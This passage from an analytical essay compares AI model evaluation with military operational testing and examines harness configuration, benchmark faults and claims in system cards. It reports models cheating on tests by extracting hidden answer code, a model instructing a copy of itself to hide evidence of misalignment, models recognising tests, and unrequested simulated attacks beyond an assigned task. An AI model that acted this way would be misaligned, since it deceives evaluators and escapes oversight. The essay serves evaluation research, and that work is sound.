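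The buyer also has less bargaining power. The Army may be the only customer for a military truck, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model to millions of other people. A sensible buyer would therefore ask for the evaluation data while several vendors are still competing, and would concentrate on the results that matter for its own use. An office that wants a model to summarise maintenance records needs the raw results on errors in long documents more than those on biology.

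### Reasons for limiting access, and the replies

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside testing also carries security risks. OpenAI's models reached the public internet during evaluations by the British institute, which had allowed internet access, and by the security company Irregular, which had intended to isolate its tests. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026 on its list of publications. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

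Evaluators can reduce these risks. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, and only a closed group inside METR can see information at the strictest level. GovAI argues that embedding allows access under stronger security controls, since the evaluator can work on the company's premises and equipment. Security is therefore a good reason to bring evaluators inside the company and a weaker one to restrict which employees they may question, though a company might fear that a conversation will stray into unrelated secrets.

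Trade secrets justify limiting publication more than limiting access. The Pentagon's rules let cleared people who need proprietary or even classified test data see it, without making it public. Anthropic's agreement with METR is similar. Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the reasons. By contrast, OpenAI's terms for Apollo let the company withhold information from the evaluators themselves to protect intellectual property, Mother Jones reported.

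Speed is harder to deal with. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico in 2024 that testing before release was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement", a remark Haven quotes. A developer with rivals close behind won't want to wait months for an outsider to learn how its systems work. GovAI proposes continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, so that evaluators already understand the company when a new model is ready. This would save time, but a quarterly report can still arrive after the release it should have informed. Transluce's pilot will last only six weeks, but Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that will also examine how evaluation results affect release decisions.

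Voluntary access also gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, while drafting their report and negotiating redactions, they were aware it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. To their credit, they disclosed this concern, and they stand by their conclusions. But an evaluator who needs a company's invitation to return is in a weaker position than DOT&E, which a contractor can't simply exclude.

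## Checking an AI developer's result: configuration, scoring and realism

Even an evaluator with full access to an AI developer's records can draw the wrong conclusion from a score. The developer may have tested the model with software that customers won't use, or counted rule-breaking attempts as successes. As with the constructed truck, the evaluator must first find out exactly what the developer tested.

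### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The foundation released both scores on the same day.

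The two harnesses gave Astra different kinds of memory. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

The headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

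| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the headline gap. Each headline score is also the best of six. This hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness the choice of setting can move the score by 45 points. (Astra did better there with no reasoning than with low effort, which ARC Prize doesn't explain.)

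Reporting a score without its harness can lead to a false comparison. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, still a very large improvement. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how retained reasoning and compaction affected Sol's results.

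Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a buyer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features, since that configuration is closer to what the Pentagon would call production-representative. But if the buyer's software can't preserve the hidden reasoning, the lower score is the safer guide.

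Even a careful report can state a result apart from its configuration. The summary of ARC Prize's post states that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. Only the body of the post explains that Astra was run through the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, and that the median covers only players who completed the level. An evaluator who copies a score into a report should therefore include the model version, harness, effort setting and tools, just as a truck's mileage should be recorded with its part numbers.

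### Three ways to score cheating

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

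The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding an attempt resembles scoring a truck's breakdown as "no test". It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, even though it sounds neutral. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

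How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An office that wants a model to write reliable software should count cheating as failure, because it would have to throw the work away. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model is dangerous, that rule may understate the danger. A model that stole the answer might also have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding the hidden code took some skill. Strict scoring is cautious when testing a truck because it makes the truck look worse, but when testing for a dangerous ability it makes the model look weaker and therefore safer.

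METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the developer.

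All three estimates also depend on METR's ability to spot cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success in each. METR believes the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who receives a developer's score should therefore ask for the instructions the model received and a transcript of every attempt. The evaluator can use the transcripts to rescore the test, much as the Army's test agency would rescore the truck maker's log.

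### Faults in the test itself

A test can also give wrong scores when the model has done nothing wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs and checks each fix with automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, which the technology news site The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems (27.6 per cent of the set) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

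The percentages imply that the set has 500 problems and that about 82 of them, or 16 per cent, had faulty tests. The share could be higher, because OpenAI checked only problems that models often failed. A model that had never seen the answers and failed all 82 could score at most about 84 per cent. Faulty tests may accept some correct solutions, so 84 per cent isn't a strict limit, but an evaluator should ask how a model scored much higher.

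Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while having seen the problems in training can make it look better. An evaluator can't assume that the two effects cancel out, since one model may have seen far more of the answers than another.

The Pentagon would require a test agency to accredit an automated test like this before using the test's results in an operational evaluation. For SWE-bench, the agency could ask several programmers to fix the same bug independently and check that the test accepts every correct fix. It could also submit plausible but incorrect fixes and check that the test rejects them.

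A sound test can still be too easy. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual review of AI, found that models take only months to master tests meant to challenge them for years. METR has a similar problem with its software tasks, and considers an estimate of 270 hours well beyond the range they can measure reliably. Similarly, an evaluator couldn't use a 200-mile track run to prove that a truck averages 1,000 miles between failures.

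### Ratings by the developer's own models

Some of the evidence that matters most exists only inside AI companies. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic therefore published an index of the share of its research and development that its Claude models lead. The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

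This is like letting the truck's manufacturer score the breakdowns, but here the rater and the model being rated are also both Claude models. A Claude model might be too generous or too harsh in rating another Claude model's work, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. A constant bias would distort the level of the index more than its trend. But if Anthropic had changed the rating model between February and August, some of the increase could come from the new rater.

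Anthropic could test the ratings by having people outside the company rescore a random sample of tasks without seeing the original ratings. If the models' ratings had Claude leading 52 of 200 tasks and the outside raters counted 40, the index for that sample would fall from 26 to 20 per cent. The outside raters would also need a written definition of "leading" a task, since one might take it to mean choosing the goal and another doing most of the work.

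Another remedy is to grade with models from several companies. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, grades one of its main tests with a rotating panel of leading models. The result then depends less on any one developer, although models from different companies may still make the same grading mistakes.

An outsider can also check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. In the original version of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different document, found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places.

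### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a truck on a test track, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's system card for that model, which acknowledges that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't mention this. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and found that the model was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

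Neither finding establishes how much recognition changed the results, but a hypothetical example shows the effect could be large. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 per cent of real tasks, but in only 1 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the measured rate will be 2.8 per cent. If its successor breaks its rules at the same rates but recognises 95 per cent of the tests, the measured rate will fall to about 1.5 per cent. The developer could then report that misbehaviour had almost halved, although the rate in real tasks would still be 10 per cent.

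METR has a similar worry about future models. It was reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported some incidents to METR that support this worry, in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developer's intentions.

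METR's optimism about Sol is open to question, because catching clumsy concealment is weak evidence that a company would catch skilful concealment. METR wrote that outsiders can't settle this by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes advice on analysing a developer's internal incidents and on whether training may suppress signs of worse behaviour.

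A model that recognises a test could also behave worse in it than in real use, for example by attacking targets more freely because it believes they are simulated. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a few points to the measured rate of misbehaviour.

The best check is to compare test results with records of real use. OpenAI found several incidents by monitoring Sol inside the company, and METR considered this monitoring a good sign. Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise as tests by basing them on real tasks that include irrelevant files and vague instructions. The National Research Council suggested a similar approach for weapons tests, in which the sequence of events is hidden from the operators.

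### When to test without safeguards

Customers receive a model with safeguards, such as filters against hacking requests, so results from testing the model without them can exaggerate the danger to the public. However, if the developer tests only the finished product, the filters may hide what the model can do.

Testing a model without its safeguards is right when the evaluator wants to know what would happen if the safeguards failed. For instance, someone might trick the filters, or steal the model and run it without them. Live-fire testers fire at the hypothetical truck for a similar reason. They need to know what a hit would do, even though they don't assume the enemy will always hit it.

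An evaluator of AI models also needs to know how often an attack would get past the safeguards. Suppose a model without safeguards completes an attack in 40 per cent of attempts, and the filters stop 95 per cent of attempts. An attacker then succeeds 2 per cent of the time. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, unless the company notices and closes the account. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so testers need to try to defeat the filters, not just send them a fixed list of bad requests. OpenAI reported that it had tested GPT-5.6's safeguards with human attackers and large-scale automated testing, and had designed them to withstand attackers who adapt.

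OpenAI gave METR two versions of Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one, which presumably lacked the usual restrictions. The British AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In more than a quarter of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assigned task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This was several times Sol's rate.

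The British result is useful evidence about what Astra may do when the filters don't stop it. It doesn't show how often the public version would complete such an attack, or how much of the increase came from greater skill. Sol may have started as many attacks as Astra but failed to finish them.

A model's results can also depend on who uses it. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI first offered the GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. Few problems among those partners would be weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work when the public uses the models.

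### What the Pentagon asks of AI-enabled systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems. DoDI 5000.98 incorrectly cites it as DoDM 5000.97. Both documents date from 9 December 2024, so the wrong number is probably a drafting error.

The manual, as issued, does not apply to generative AI, which includes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, or to reinforcement learning. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, because the methods for testing such models are the most mature. Department of Defense officials planned to extend the manual when they had suitable methods for testing the other types of AI. The manual is not entirely consistent about excluding generative AI, because it also requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, the false or nonsensical content that generative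 models sometimes produce.

Suppose the hypothetical truck came with software that predicts breakdowns from engine vibrations. The manual would require four datasets. The manufacturer would train the software on one and tune it on another. The manufacturer and the government would share a third so that both evaluated the software the same way. The fourth, the independent test dataset, would have no recordings in common with the others, and the manufacturer would never see it. It would have to represent operational conditions and include new situations, such as vibrations from a desert road, and faulty inputs, such as readings from a loose sensor.

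The programme manager appoints a trusted agent, who helps the testers identify and maintain these test datasets and works with the test organisations to keep the independent data away from the developer. This would help prevent the problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where models had seen some of the tasks in training. However, the manager has an interest in a good result, so evaluators should check who the agent is and who can open the files.

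The testers also need access to the model. The manual directs test organisations to work with the programme manager on contracts that cover the training data, the model's architecture and trained parameters (the numbers it has learned), and the developer's computing environment. The access must be detailed enough for testers to evaluate the developer's performance results. By comparison, METR could use GPT-5.6 Sol only through an interface, although it could see the model's reasoning.

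A model needs retesting even after it passes, because both the model and its surroundings can change. In data drift, the inputs gradually become different from those the model learned from. If the Army changes the truck's engine oil, for example, the software might become less accurate even though its code is the same. The Department of Defense requires triggers for re-evaluating systems in service, and these should cover such changes. Under the manual, test plans must also specify when and how often the model is retrained, including during the test itself, and what testing must follow.

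METR has used a less formal version of this approach. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk in November 2025 partly because its earlier evaluation of GPT-5 had found little danger from small improvements. METR believed that no changes to the new model's architecture, training incentives or available tools were critical to the risk. It also ran a new test, which gave an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. An evaluator can reuse old results in this way only if the developer discloses what it has changed.

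A government office that buys a generative model may not get the trained parameters, but it can write its own test questions, keep them secret and rerun them after every update. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers guidance on the developer's tests.

### Models without a single mission

The comparison with weapons is weakest for realism. The hypothetical truck has to deliver ammunition before dawn, and evaluators can ask whether a test resembles that mission. A general-purpose model has no single mission. One customer uses it to summarise maintenance records and another to write software, so a test that is realistic for one may be irrelevant to the other.

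Averaging over many tasks doesn't solve this. Suppose a model summarises short documents correctly 99 per cent of the time and long ones 80 per cent of the time. An office where nine in ten documents are short can expect 97 per cent of its summaries to be correct, but an office where nine in ten are long can expect only 82 per cent. A developer could honestly publish either figure, and it would mislead the office with the other mix of documents.

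An evaluator can supply the mission missing from a developer's test by starting with a particular use. For example, an office that uses AI to summarise maintenance records could collect a few hundred real ones, note how many are long, and have its own mechanics judge the summaries. Involving the mechanics also tests the people who use the system. The Pentagon's manual requires evaluators to consider whether users can predict what an AI-enabled system will do and recognise unexpected behaviour, which a test without users can't measure.

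When testing for dangerous abilities, the evaluator can define the mission as something an attacker would try to do with the model. Breaking into a hospital's network, for example, is specific enough to test, even if the model has many unrelated uses. But nobody can list every harmful use in advance, so no set of such tests can establish that a general-purpose model is safe for every purpose.

### An acceptance sheet for GPT-6 Astra

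The sheet below applies these conditions to the kind of result developers put in system cards. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra did so in 0 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time.

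The ratings apply to that claim as OpenAI worded it. "Unknown" means the evaluator would have to look for the answer in the model's full documentation or ask OpenAI.

| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear question | Met | The test measures whether a model exceeds its authorised scope |
| Scoring criteria fixed in advance | Unknown | OpenAI could have defined "beyond scope" before or after seeing the results |
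| Outside observer | Unknown | The claim doesn't mention one |
| Raw results | Unknown | An evaluator needs the transcripts to rescore the cases |
| Configuration | Partly met | OpenAI named both models, but described the safeguards only for Sol |
| Sample size | Unknown | The claim gives percentages without the number of attempts |
| Sound test | Unknown | An evaluator would need to confirm that the test detects known violations |
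| Independence | Unmet | OpenAI designed the test and reported the result for its own model |
| Realistic conditions | Partly met | A real incident informed the test, but Astra may have recognised it |
| Agreement with other evidence | Unmet | In the British test, Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than Sol |
| Still valid after updates | Unknown | The result applies only to the version OpenAI tested |

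The most urgent question is whether both models ran with the same safeguards. If Sol ran without them and Astra ran with them, the difference between 48 and 0 per cent could come from the safeguards instead of an improvement in the model.

The number of attempts matters almost as much, because a result of 0 per cent doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If Astra had no violations in 50 independent attempts, its true rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 attempts, the limit would be about 0.3 per cent. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. If that many agents each faced one such task, even a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean that about four of them went beyond their scope.

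The British test and OpenAI's rank the models in opposite orders, so an evaluator shouldn't use OpenAI's result as a general measure of whether Astra stays within its limits. The British result doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure is wrong, because the institute tested a pre-release version on different tasks, with the hacking filters off, and counted completed attacks.

On this evidence, an evaluator could accept the claim only for planning further tests. It gives some reason to expect that Astra will stay in scope more often than Sol did in situations like those OpenAI tested, and a buyer could check this in a trial with no access to outside networks. The claim isn't enough to justify letting Astra work unsupervised on systems where one violation would be serious. For that, the evaluator would need the transcripts, matching safeguards for both models, and a new test with secret tasks from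 the buyer's own work.
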